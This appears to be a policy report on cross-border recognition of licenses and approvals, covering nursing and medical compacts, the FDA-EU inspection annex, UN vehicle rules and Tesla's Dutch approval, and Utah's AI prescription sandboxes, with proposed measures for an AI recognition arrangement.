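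DePasquale and Stange found no effect of the nurse licensure compact on whether nurses worked, how much they earned or whether they crossed a state line to work. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 0.6 percentage points in the share of nurses in the labor force. In 189 border counties, where nurses had the most to gain, they rule out a rise of more than about 0.2 points in the share working in another compact state. Nurse staffing at 7,727 hospitals did not change measurably either. However, nurses' hours rose by 2.5 percent when they compared only states that joined at some point, and by 4.8 percent when they compared only counties that the compact affected.

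Shakya, Ghosh and Norris, however, calculated that compact nurses are 11 percent more likely to move and work in other compact states, according to the think tank Brookings. This result conflicts less than it seems to with DePasquale and Stange's. Among the fifth of health workers most likely to move, about 5.7 percent changed states in a year, so an 11 percent increase would be only 0.6 percentage points. DePasquale and Stange estimated an increase of 1.5 points for nurses in this group and could not distinguish even that from zero, so their data could not have detected the smaller effect.

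The compact may have changed little because it removed a small barrier. Nurses already took the same national examination everywhere, and a license in a new state cost at most about $250 and took at most about six weeks. Few nurses used the new right at first. Brookings puts take-up of the multistate license at 1.6 percent in 2008 and 24 percent in 2020. The surveys also could not show which nurses treated patients by phone or worked in several states at once. A nurse who would have taken an out-of-state job without the compact still saves the fee and the wait, a benefit that employment statistics do not record.

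Gradual adoption makes the compact's effect harder to measure. Membership was worth less in 2000, when only four states had implemented the compact, than in 2012, when about half had. DePasquale and Stange allowed for this by giving more weight to a state's membership as the states that usually sent it workers also joined. A study that only marks each state as in or out would average the early years, when membership was worth less, with the later ones.

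States also choose whether to join. If they join because they are losing nurses, comparing them with other states makes the compact look worse than it is. If they join because many nurses already commute, the compact looks better than it is. Nurses who want to move may also settle where their license is valid. *Nurses Without Borders* (2019) avoids this problem by studying the spouses of active-duty service members, who have little say in where they live.

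### Universal recognition and telehealth

Laws like Arizona's seem to have had larger effects. Bae and Timmons (Cato Institute, 2023) compared states with and without universal recognition for 21 licensed occupations that compacts generally do not cover. The share of license holders who were employed rose by 0.98 percentage points after states adopted the policy. Migration into those states rose by 0.77 points, according to CLEAR's *New study*, a notice from an association of licensing regulators. The Archbridge Institute reports that migration rose by nearly 50 percent among people whose licenses had been hard to transfer, and that effects vary by state because the laws differ.

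Recognition would plausibly help these workers more than nurses, since many of them would otherwise have had to retrain. But most of the laws date from 2019 or later, and the pandemic and the recovery from it may have affected adopting states differently from other states. The 50 percent figure also looks high beside an estimate from the Knee Center (2024), a licensing research center at West Virginia University, that licensing as a whole may have cut movement between states by up to 7 percent. Both figures can be right if the most restricted group was small and rarely moved.

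Deyo and Plemmons (2022) used tax records in *Have license, will travel* to compare neighboring counties on either side of a state line. Each year, counties in states with universal recognition gained an average of 11 more tax filers and 22 more dependents from adjoining counties in states without it. Tax records do not show people's occupations, so some of these families may have moved for other reasons. In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the geographer Thomas Cooke found no effect of licensing on interstate migration and judged the evidence for one to be weak. He argues that people thinking of moving care more about family and local amenities.

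*Healthcare across Boundaries* (Zhou, Li and Burtch, 2022) found that physicians in states that joined the medical compact obtained more licenses and earned more from Medicare, the federal health program for older people. This shows that physicians used the compact, but not that more patients got care, because some of the extra income may have come from patients who switched doctors. Physicians obtained few licenses each through the compact at first. When it had 29 member states, it had issued 6,671 licenses to 4,446 physicians, an average of one and a half each (Robeznieks, *Interstate medical licensure by the numbers*).

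Goetz tracked psychologists' listings on a large search site for mental health care and found that listings in a state rose by 7.7 percent within a year of its joining PSYPACT, the psychologists' licensure compact. All of the increase came from psychologists already in the state who had not listed on the site before, so counting only visiting psychologists would have made the compact look like a failure. The rise was greatest where licenses had been expensive, which suggests that local psychologists were responding to the threat of outside competition, an effect the compact's drafters probably did not expect.

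Permission to practice across a border evidently does not bring care to everyone on the other side. *Expansion of Telehealth Availability for Mental Health Care After State-Level Policy Changes* (McBain et al., 2023) examined four state policies, including membership in the physician and psychologist compacts. Clinics expanded telehealth more where states had these policies, but less in the counties with the largest shares of Black residents, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Brown University's *Growth in telemedicine has not improved mental health care access* (2026) describes an analysis of Medicare bills in which virtual visits did not help specialists reach significantly more people in underserved areas.

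### Trade and repeated inspections

Economists mostly measure the effects of product recognition agreements with gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from their size and distance. They then check whether pairs with an agreement trade more than predicted. Mexico's recognition arrangement with Canada and the United States for electronics raised exports of the covered products by about 23 percent. In *Mutual Recognition of Accreditation*, Blind found more food, drink and tobacco trade from 2000 to 2008 between countries whose accreditors recognized one another's certificates. But countries tend to sign agreements with partners they already trade with heavily, so some of these gains may predate the agreements.

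Countries outside a recognition agreement may gain less from it than members do. Chen and Mattoo (2004) found in *Regionalism in Standards* that regional agreements on standards increased trade among members but not necessarily with other countries. Mutual recognition agreements raised trade more evenly between members and outsiders, unless they limited the benefit to goods made in member countries. An AI arrangement that admitted only systems developed by its members would probably also benefit outsiders less.

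Jang (2018) argues in *How do mutual recognition agreements influence trade?* that an agreement should raise trade most where technical barriers had been restricting it. By that reasoning, an agreement between countries with similar rules may do little to increase trade. An unimplemented agreement, like most of the 1998 deal between the United States and the EU, should have no effect, but a model that records only whether an agreement was signed will still count it.

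The medicines annex allows a more direct count of the duplicate work that governments avoid. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that by late 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. *MRA: 25% less FDA Inspection in the EU* quotes the agency as saying it cut routine inspections there by a quarter that year. *Drug Safety* (2024), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that European inspections within Europe replaced about 100 FDA inspections in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 in 2023. The 2023 figure equals nearly a fifth of the 1,065 inspections the FDA carried out itself.

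European reports cannot replace every FDA visit. Some cover a different part of a factory's work, and some products, such as sunscreen and fluoride toothpaste, count as drugs in the United States but as cosmetics in Europe. Reports from countries without a recognition agreement are harder to use because FDA staff must judge each one separately. One that GAO mentions was only three pages long. From 2021 to 2023, the FDA used more than 100 European reports in reviewing drug applications and fewer than 20 from all other foreign regulators. This suggests that spending years assessing each European authority was worthwhile.

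The most recent figures are harder to interpret. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported 198 partner inspections in fiscal year 2024, and FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* lists only 61 for 2025. Yet the FDA used 69 partner inspections to judge pending applications in 2025, more than in any earlier year. The agency's own quality inspections also rose, from 972 to 1,248. Depending on which count of partner inspections is used, avoided work either fell sharply or reached a record high.

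The FDA expected the annex to free inspectors for riskier factories, and Citeline's *Inspection Data Reveals US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement's Impact On China and India* reported a shift of attention toward Asia in 2019. But the FDA then lost experienced inspectors faster than it could replace them, and in 2023 it carried out 36 percent fewer inspections than in 2019. It might have covered even fewer factories without the annex, but nobody can observe that.

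### How little the safety record shows

Researchers have studied safety and quality much less than movement and trade. DePasquale and Stange found no change in the number of nurses per hospital admission, but staffing is only an indirect sign of how well patients do. For medicines, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found a lack of data on the successes and difficulties of recognition and asked regulators to set up indicators. Abdoo, an FDA official, agreed that the agency needed more than operational counts.

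The lack of evidence of harm is only weakly reassuring, because most schemes could not have detected a moderate increase. Suppose boards each year discipline four in every 1,000 practitioners who work only in their home state and six in every 1,000 who also work in other states. Researchers would need about 19,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Almost 7,000 people a year receive privileges under the physical therapy compact, so even with perfect reporting, researchers would need almost three years of records to detect a 50 percent higher discipline rate among visiting therapists.

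The nursing compact is large enough, but remote states do not receive applications that would identify the nurses treating their residents, so researchers cannot easily form the two groups. Complaints since 2000 would probably have revealed a very large rise in harm, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed, especially since boards and hospitals do not always report what they know.

The medicines annex has a similar gap. The FDA publishes its own inspection results together with its partners', so outsiders cannot compare them. In 2025, 10.7 percent of inspections in Europe ended in the most serious category, compared with 18 percent worldwide. The lower European rate could reflect better factories or more lenient inspectors. The FDA could find out by inspecting a random sample of factories soon after European inspectors visit them, though this would use up some of the time the annex saves.

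### Baselines for an AI arrangement

Members of an AI arrangement could avoid most of these problems by deciding what to measure, and collecting the first figures, before it begins.

| Measure | What to count | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Time to admission | Days from the first application anywhere to permission in each member | Similar systems before the start, and in jurisdictions that stay out |
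| Assessments avoided | Reviews that a member had planned and then dropped | Each member's published review plan |
| Faults missed | Serious faults that a second, independent reviewer finds after an approval | Double reviews carried out before the start |
| Days to suspension | Days from the first warning anyone held until every member has acted | Past recalls that each member handled alone, and practice alerts |

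Members need to compare their time to admission with that of non-members, because reviews may speed up everywhere as regulators gain experience. If the average falls from 200 days to 120 among members and from 200 to 160 elsewhere, members can attribute 40 of the 80 days saved to recognition. They should also count the systems that the arrangement excludes, because a scheme can achieve short times by turning away the hardest cases. Britain's fast route for medicines approved abroad, for example, leaves out orphan drugs and new kinds of active ingredient, among others, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*. Companies' impressions are a poor substitute for recorded dates. In a survey that *Reliance into Action* describes, 95 percent of drug companies named faster approval as a benefit of relying on another regulator's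 work, but two-thirds complained of extra local paperwork.

Many AI systems need no permission today, so their waiting time is zero and recognition can only lengthen it. Counting reviews that would never have happened can also inflate the number of assessments avoided. In the earlier example of 20 jurisdictions and 20 updates a year, sharing reviews seems to save 380 of 400. If only six of the jurisdictions would have reviewed the updates, there would have been 120 reviews without sharing, and the saving is 100. Each member should therefore publish its planned reviews in advance, much as the FDA lists the factories it plans to inspect.

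Faults missed is the most important measure and the most expensive, because a second reviewer has to check each system again. By the same arithmetic as for a repaired model, if reviewers check 60 approved systems and find no serious fault that the first assessor missed, members can be about 95 percent confident that such faults occur in fewer than 5 percent of approved systems, assuming the second reviewer would have caught them. At 20 shared reviews a year, members would need three years to reach 60 even if they repeated every review.

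Two reviewers can also estimate how many faults both of them missed. Suppose the first finds 20 faults in a group of systems and the second finds 15, including 12 that the first had found. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first's 20, or 60 percent. If its 15 are also 60 percent of all the faults, there are 25 in total. The two found 23 between them, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults, as the American and European authorities did with the 737 MAX. A random draw should decide which systems the second reviewer examines, so that neither regulators nor developers can steer it toward easy ones.

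Members should count the days to suspension from the earliest record of the fault that any member, developer or deployer held, even if nobody had read it. Otherwise a company that rarely checks its records will appear to respond quickly. Serious faults may be too rare to produce a useful average, so the members' joint body could send out a practice alert each year without notice and time the responses. It should report the slowest member's time as well as the average, and list any members that never responded. The average leaves those members out, so it can improve as more of them ignore the alerts.

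## Driving systems approved in one country and used in others

Driving software is the most developed example so far of an AI-based system that one authority approves and people in several countries use. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised driving software, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road. By October, drivers in seven other European countries could use it, and at least five of those countries had run no tests of their own. In June a UN forum adopted rules for cars that drive without anyone watching the road.

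### Two agreements on vehicle rules

Both developments build on the 1958 Agreement, a treaty whose members accept one another's type approvals. Members write UN Regulations, each of which sets requirements and tests for one feature, such as headlamps, and each member chooses which regulations to apply. Under the treaty (United Nations, 2016), a member that applies a regulation must accept approvals that others grant under it "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking." If Japan approves a headlamp, France cannot test it again before letting it onto the market. France can keep different national rules for headlamps but must accept the Japanese approval as an alternative to meeting them.

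Members have several protections in return. A new regulation needs four-fifths of the votes cast, and fails if more than a fifth of the members object within the next six months. A member can decline to apply a regulation, or stop applying it on a year's notice. On request, authorities must send one another the information behind any approval. If Sweden finds that an approved headlamp breaks the technical requirements, it notifies the authority that issued the approval, which must tell all the other members and get the fault corrected. Sweden can ban the headlamp in the meantime. If the fault remains after three months, the issuing authority must suspend or withdraw the approval, though it can take up to three more months if no member objects. The nursing compact divides powers in the same way.

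The 1998 Agreement has common technical rules but no mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China belong to it and not to the 1958 Agreement. Members of the 1998 Agreement adopt global technical regulations by consensus, and each country then decides through its own procedures whether to write all or part of a regulation into national law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that a country unable to do so notifies the other members of the reason. NHTSA has no approvals to exchange because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

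On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which oversees both treaties, adopted closely matching rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China and the United States among the supporters, but a British approval under No. 185 will have no legal effect in any of them. China is writing national rules that add detail to the global text. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. The shared text may still save manufacturers some work, since much of the evidence they prepare for one country should be usable in another.

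UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives members six months to object. It is unlikely that more than a fifth of members will object, since so many large markets are in favor.

### What Regulation No. 185 requires

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles whose software does all the driving under stated conditions, such as on highways in dry weather. The software must drive at least as safely as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. A regulation on brakes can set a stopping distance and fail any car that exceeds it, but no list of such tests could cover every situation a driving system meets. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks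 vehicle rules, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained that No. 185 therefore relies less on pass marks than on the manufacturer's procedures, its argument that the system is safe and its monitoring after sale.

A manufacturer must have a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the last car is retired. Auditors check it, much as they check a company's procedures for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

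The manufacturer must also submit a *safety case*, which consists of claims about the system, arguments for them and supporting evidence. One claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians at unlit crossings. The argument could be that its sensors detect people in the dark early enough for it to brake, and the evidence could be thousands of simulated crossings and a smaller number on a test track. Since much of the evidence may come from simulation, the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is realistic enough to trust.

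The authority then runs confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors choose situations from the safety case, run them on the road or in simulation, and test the system beyond the conditions the manufacturer designed it for. The guidance would not require testing laboratories to be accredited, although accreditation is the usual basis for accepting a foreign laboratory's work.

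Manufacturers must monitor their cars after sale and report serious incidents, and each car must carry a device that records safety data. These duties matter more for driving software than for headlamps, because rare failures may not appear until many cars are in use. However, the treaty requires the authority that issued an approval to alert other members only when it finds that a product breaks the rules or differs from the approved design. A series of near misses may not be evidence of either, so a country that accepted the approval could learn of the pattern late unless its officials ask for the reports.

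Recognition will also be harder because competent assessors can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British experts reported in the fall of 2026 that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision and some assessment provisions match no requirement. Two authorities could therefore check different things and issue the same approval. The guidance is meant to narrow such differences without adding obligations, and the forum expects to vote on it in March 2027.

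Switzerland asked whether the regulation's rules on the competence of authorities also apply to countries that accept approvals but don't grant them. The British delegate answered that the rules apply only to authorities that grant approvals. That is reasonable if the aim is to spare small countries the cost of hiring experts, and Common Criteria members that accept certificates without issuing them are in a similar position. But a country without experts will find it hard to show that an approved car breaks the rules. The treaty lets a member ban a product for breaking technical requirements, and when the requirement is "no unreasonable risk," the ban depends on an argument about what is reasonable. Members have to settle such disagreements by negotiation.

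### Local traffic rules and software updates

A headlamp works the same way in France and Japan, but a driving system has to obey each country's traffic laws. An authority that approves a driving system for several countries has to judge whether the system will follow laws that the authority's own officials may not know well.

Germany has proposed amending an older regulation on automated lane keeping so that, before approving a system, the issuing authority must notify the other countries where it will operate and provide evidence that it can follow their traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. A later version requires at least 30 days' notice and adds review periods and a way to resolve disputes. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA oppose mandatory advance notice, though they would share safety documents and a list of the countries whose rules the system meets, GlobalAutoRegs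 reports. Thirty days is a small delay for a product that may take more than a year to assess, and it would let officials who know the local roads look for errors before the cars arrive.

The handling of updates is a bigger gap. In May 2026 the group that drafted No. 185 listed among its future work a review of the mutual recognition provisions and how large a change to a system should count as an update that needs attention. Until members agree on a threshold, one authority may treat a retrained model as a minor revision while another asks for a new safety case.

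In October the Netherlands proposed an audited AI management system covering how a company collects data, develops and tests models, and controls changes. One aim was to avoid reapproving every model update. This would amount to recognizing the developer instead of each version of the software. That could be a problem for the single AI models some manufacturers now use for the whole driving task, from reading the camera images to deciding how to steer. The same month, Japan pointed out that outsiders can see little of how such a model decides, that its behavior is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Retraining could also change its behavior in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. A management audit might be enough for a change to the maps or the dashboard, but a retrained driving model should at least have to repeat the authority's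 confirmatory tests.

Britain and its approval agency suggested saving effort in a different way, by approving the driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then sell the system to several carmakers after a single assessment. The British paper acknowledged that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that it could be unclear which company was legally responsible. Hospitals and banks that build on another company's AI model face the same problems.

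### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's software

RDW approved Tesla's software, then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that assist a driver, rather than under No. 185. Under the text the United Nations adopted, these systems "do not completely take over the driving task," so the driver remains responsible. The approval followed 18 months of assessment, 1.6 million kilometers of driving in Europe and checks against more than 400 requirements, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the software on.

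Regulation No. 171 did not cover everything Tesla's software does. Amendments described in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) would let a car start maneuvers by itself outside highways, but only while the driver's hands are on the wheel. Tesla's software allows hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's vehicle approval law, provides an exemption for designs that do not fit the existing rules.

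A manufacturer that wants an Article 39 exemption must explain why its technology conflicts with the rules and use test results to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that follows them. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and must send the file to the European Commission and the other member countries. Any of those countries may accept the provisional approval in its own territory by notifying the issuing authority in writing. For the exemption to apply across the EU, the Commission has to authorize it after a vote by a committee of member countries. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

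| Route | Which countries must accept the approval | How a country can stay out |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement | Every member that applies the regulation | Decline to apply it, or leave on a year's notice |
| Provisional approval under Article 39 | None | Do nothing |
| EU-wide authorization under Article 39 | All 27 EU countries | Restrict vehicles that it finds to be a serious risk |
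| Global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement | None, since the treaty recognizes no approvals | Explain why it cannot adopt the text |

A provisional approval therefore takes effect in other countries only if their governments choose to accept it, so the Tesla case tests trust better than an ordinary type approval does. Germany must by law accept a headlamp approved in France, whether or not it trusts the French authority.

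Other countries should have weighed the limits of the Dutch evidence. Human drivers in the safer European countries have roughly one fatal crash every 200 million kilometers. At that rate, they would average 0.008 fatal crashes in 1.6 million kilometers, so driving that far without one shows almost nothing about the risk of fatal crashes. To be 95 percent confident that the software was no worse than human drivers, RDW would have needed about 600 million kilometers without a fatal crash, some 375 times as many as it had. Test drivers are also likely to be more attentive than ordinary customers. RDW's case for the software therefore depends mainly on how it performed against the 400 requirements, and those results are confidential.

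### Countries that accepted the Dutch decision and countries that waited

By September 2026, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests. The Czech Republic and Croatia had joined them by early October, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Countries as small as Estonia and Slovenia could hardly carry out an 18-month assessment of every new driving system, so it made sense for them to rely on RDW. Belgium and Denmark, which have more staff, relied on it too. Their acceptance doesn't show that RDW's review was good. EU vehicle law has no system for grading authorities the way the FDA graded Europe's medicines inspectors, so these countries were trusting RDW's general reputation for approving vehicles.

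Germany has not recognized the Dutch approval. Its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September to discuss technical details and liability, and then backed prompt approval for the whole EU. The ministry and Tesla agreed that the software could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 percent because, the ministry said, small excesses sometimes keep traffic flowing. Tesla also offered to rename the product Tesla Assisted Driving because the ministry considered the old name misleading (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Bilger said Germany would consider acting alone if the EU did not agree. Germany evidently trusted RDW's testing, but not its decisions about speed and the product's name.

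The Dutch approval had let the software exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent, or 75 kilometers an hour in a 50 zone. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on November 3 RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a 10 percent cap. The cap lowered the maximum in that zone to 55 and applies to the software in Europe, including in countries that had accepted the higher margin.

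The pressure for a lower speed margin seems to have come mostly from countries that had not accepted the approval. Speeding had become a main obstacle to an EU-wide decision, and Sweden and France were among the countries with concerns. A country that accepts an approval early helps its drivers sooner but gives up much of its bargaining power. It could keep some by accepting for a limited period, or on condition that the speed margin stays below a stated figure.

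A second authority can accept that the software reliably goes no more than 50 percent over the speed limit and still object to letting it drive that fast, so Sweden's and France's reluctance does not imply distrust of Dutch engineers. Article 39 handles such disagreements better than an ordinary type approval would, because it lets a country refuse without proving that the product is defective.

EU governments were due to vote in October 2026, but the vote was delayed until at least December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on December 1, gave December 15 as a possible date. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The eight countries where drivers can already use the software have about 57 million people, or 13 percent of the EU's 450 million. If Germany and all eight voted in favor, they would represent about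 31 percent, so Tesla would still need several other large countries.

### One authority's review and a closed file

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit that campaigns for safer roads, opposed a quick EU-wide approval from the start. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that an unelected committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads after a single national approval. In June, ETSC wrote to EU transport ministers that a crash in the United States had exposed a gap in European oversight.

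The complaint about relying on one review is stronger than the complaint about the committee. The committee's members represent elected governments, and most technical rules for cars are made in much the same way. But if the officials from 27 countries who will vote all work from the Dutch file, they may all miss whatever RDW missed, as European regulators did with the 737 MAX. The committee could reduce that risk by having one or two other authorities run their own tests before the vote, perhaps on icy Swedish roads or in Paris traffic. Germany's talks with Tesla produced a better speed limit, but they were no substitute for such tests.

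RDW's best answer to ETSC is that its assessment was long and detailed, and no other European authority has repeated it. The approval also left out the most aggressive driving mode, Mad Max, which is available in the United States. Tesla mainly argues that the software saves lives, but experts who examined the company's own study told Reuters it provided no evidence of that. Tesla has since agreed to change the speed margin and the name, but neither change lets outsiders check how the software performed.

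Tesla asked in 2024 for the assessment to stay confidential, and it has remained so. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the file may contain details of Tesla's software that a rival could copy. The evidence can be withheld from the public and still reach other regulators, because Article 39 requires RDW to send them its file and the 1958 Agreement gives members a right to ask for the information behind an approval. But crash researchers, safety groups and drivers cannot see it, and they might notice a problem that officials missed.

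RDW could address most of this by publishing a summary of the requirements it checked, the conditions in which it tested the software, how often test drivers had to intervene, and the limits it imposed. The summary would not reveal how the software works, and it would let outside experts advise the countries that have to decide whether to accept the approval. If Tesla objected to publishing even the number of interventions, governments would have good reason to hesitate.

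### Who is responsible at the wheel

The approval of Tesla's software assumes that drivers pay attention, but some do not. NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted while using the software, 17 posted in 2026, and 13 citations of drivers in California. The car tracks the driver's eyes, head and steering, but owners have defeated the monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress from Illinois, asked US regulators whether the cabin camera works when a driver covers it. He also questioned a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD," which could lead them to rely on the software when they should stop and rest.

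These cases come from the United States, where the software and the rules differ, so they do not show how often Europeans fall asleep. They do show that making the driver legally responsible is not a safety measure in itself, since blaming a sleeping driver for a crash does not help the cyclist who was hit. European authorities should therefore test driver monitoring against the tricks owners already use to defeat it, and RDW's file should record whether RDW did so.

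Countries probably find it easier to accept the approval because the driver remains responsible. When Denmark accepts the Dutch approval, a driver who answers to Danish law is still supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Under No. 185, the software drives, so the receiving country depends much more on the approving authority's judgment. A government's acceptance of Tesla's software does not show that it would accept a driverless car on the same evidence.

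*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that No. 185 covers two kinds of system. One kind needs a person who can take over when asked, and the car must check that this person is ready. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe condition, for example by stopping at the roadside. The other kind needs no such person, so everyone in the car can be a passenger, even someone asleep in the back seat. Neither kind of approval settles who pays after a crash, which depends on national law and, in the EU, on the Product Liability Directive.

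The handover of control from the car to the person is the hardest part to regulate, because for a time neither might be driving. ETSC criticizes the Dutch approval, but in October 2026 it joined the Netherlands, Canada, Finland and Norway in proposing stricter rules for the handover. The person would have to be in a position to use the controls and have responded properly to the handover. The car would have to stop any film when the handover began, give up control gradually, and bring itself to a safe condition if the person was not ready in time. All members that apply No. 185 would have to follow the new rules if four-fifths of the votes cast were in favor and no more than a fifth of those members objected.

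## Clinical AI licensed in one state and used in others

Tesla's European approval relies on a driver who stays responsible for what the software does, and physicians in Utah play a similar role for AI programs that prescribe medicine. The state let software renew existing prescriptions from January 2026 and issue new ones for acne from October. Some researchers and one think tank want to go further and license such software much as states license clinicians. That would raise the question of whether one state's license is valid in another, which compacts answer for nurses.

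### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, a program that relaxes some rules for a supervised trial. The agency that enforces a rule must also sign before the office can set it aside. A trial lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

Its first medical trial was with Doctronic, a company that markets its software as an AI doctor. A patient with a chronic condition asks the program to renew a prescription that a clinician wrote. The program checks the patient's identity and the prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. It can renew for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches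 a pharmacy. In the second, a physician checks each renewal soon after it reaches the pharmacy, and in the third, physicians check only a random sample.

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, since patients who keep refilling without a proper assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

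The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. Their answer was a fair reason not to stop the first phase, but the board's letter was about software renewing prescriptions without a physician, which the later phases are meant to allow.

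The early results gave little support to either side. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the program and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the program might exploit, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Slides from the State of Utah reported that physicians agreed with the program as often as they agreed with one another, which is encouraging. But if the physicians saw the program's recommendation before deciding, part of that agreement may be deference.

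The office has since tightened the terms. Doctronic could originally have left the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, so riskier drugs cannot leave the first phase on the basis of good results with simple ones. The office also removed two drugs from the list, and a medical board working group now reviews new proposals before approval.

### New prescriptions for acne

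Nolla Health's trial lets software decide on a first treatment for acne. Its app examines photographs of the patient's face, asks for a medical history and scores the severity of the acne (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and it must turn away minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

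The thresholds for Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medicines, come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Most of the others come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Company | Cases that physicians approve in advance | What it must show to advance | Later oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
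| Doctronic | All, until a group of medicines reaches 250 | The benchmarks in its agreement, and the office's approval | Review soon after each renewal, then random samples |
| Legion Health | The first 250 | More than 98% agreement | Review of the next 1,000 afterward, with a 99% threshold, then samples |
| Nolla Health | The first 100, with two physicians on each | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Review afterward up to 500, then monthly audits of at least 10% |

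A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must block the prescription. Meeting the requirement to miss none proves little in a small trial. If one patient in 20 has such a condition, 500 cases would include about 25 of them, and a program that missed 11 percent of hard stops would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 25. If five states ran the same version and pooled their records, they would have about 125 such patients, and catching every one would rule out a miss rate above about 2.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. Sharing evidence would help even if each state still made its own decision.

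Utah makes up for weak early evidence with safeguards that apply later. After a serious injury or system failure, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, stop automatic prescriptions and return to full physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Participants must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or self-insure.

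### What other states could accept from Utah

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given software a "medical license, whether or not we want to call it that." Utah's AI office denies this. Every prescription goes out under the license of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. The agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. It does not count as an endorsement, and the office can end it for any reason.

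A nurse's license is a finding that she is competent, which a neighboring state such as Colorado can choose to accept. Utah's agreement with Doctronic only temporarily waives Utah's own rules, so Colorado's still apply. Doctronic's physicians could get Colorado licenses through the physician compact, but those licenses would not authorize a program to renew prescriptions without a physician. Colorado could still use Utah's evidence. It might skip the first 250 reviews of a group of medicines if Utah had already done them on the same version of the software and shared the cases where physicians disagreed with its decisions.

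More states may soon have to decide whether to accept clinical AI licensed in another state. Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted sandboxes for healthcare AI by June 2026, and seven more states had bills pending, according to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026), a presentation by a lawyer at the Federation of State Medical Boards. *Testing the Future of AI*, an overview by the law firm Manatt, suggests that states with similar sandboxes could admit one another's participants.

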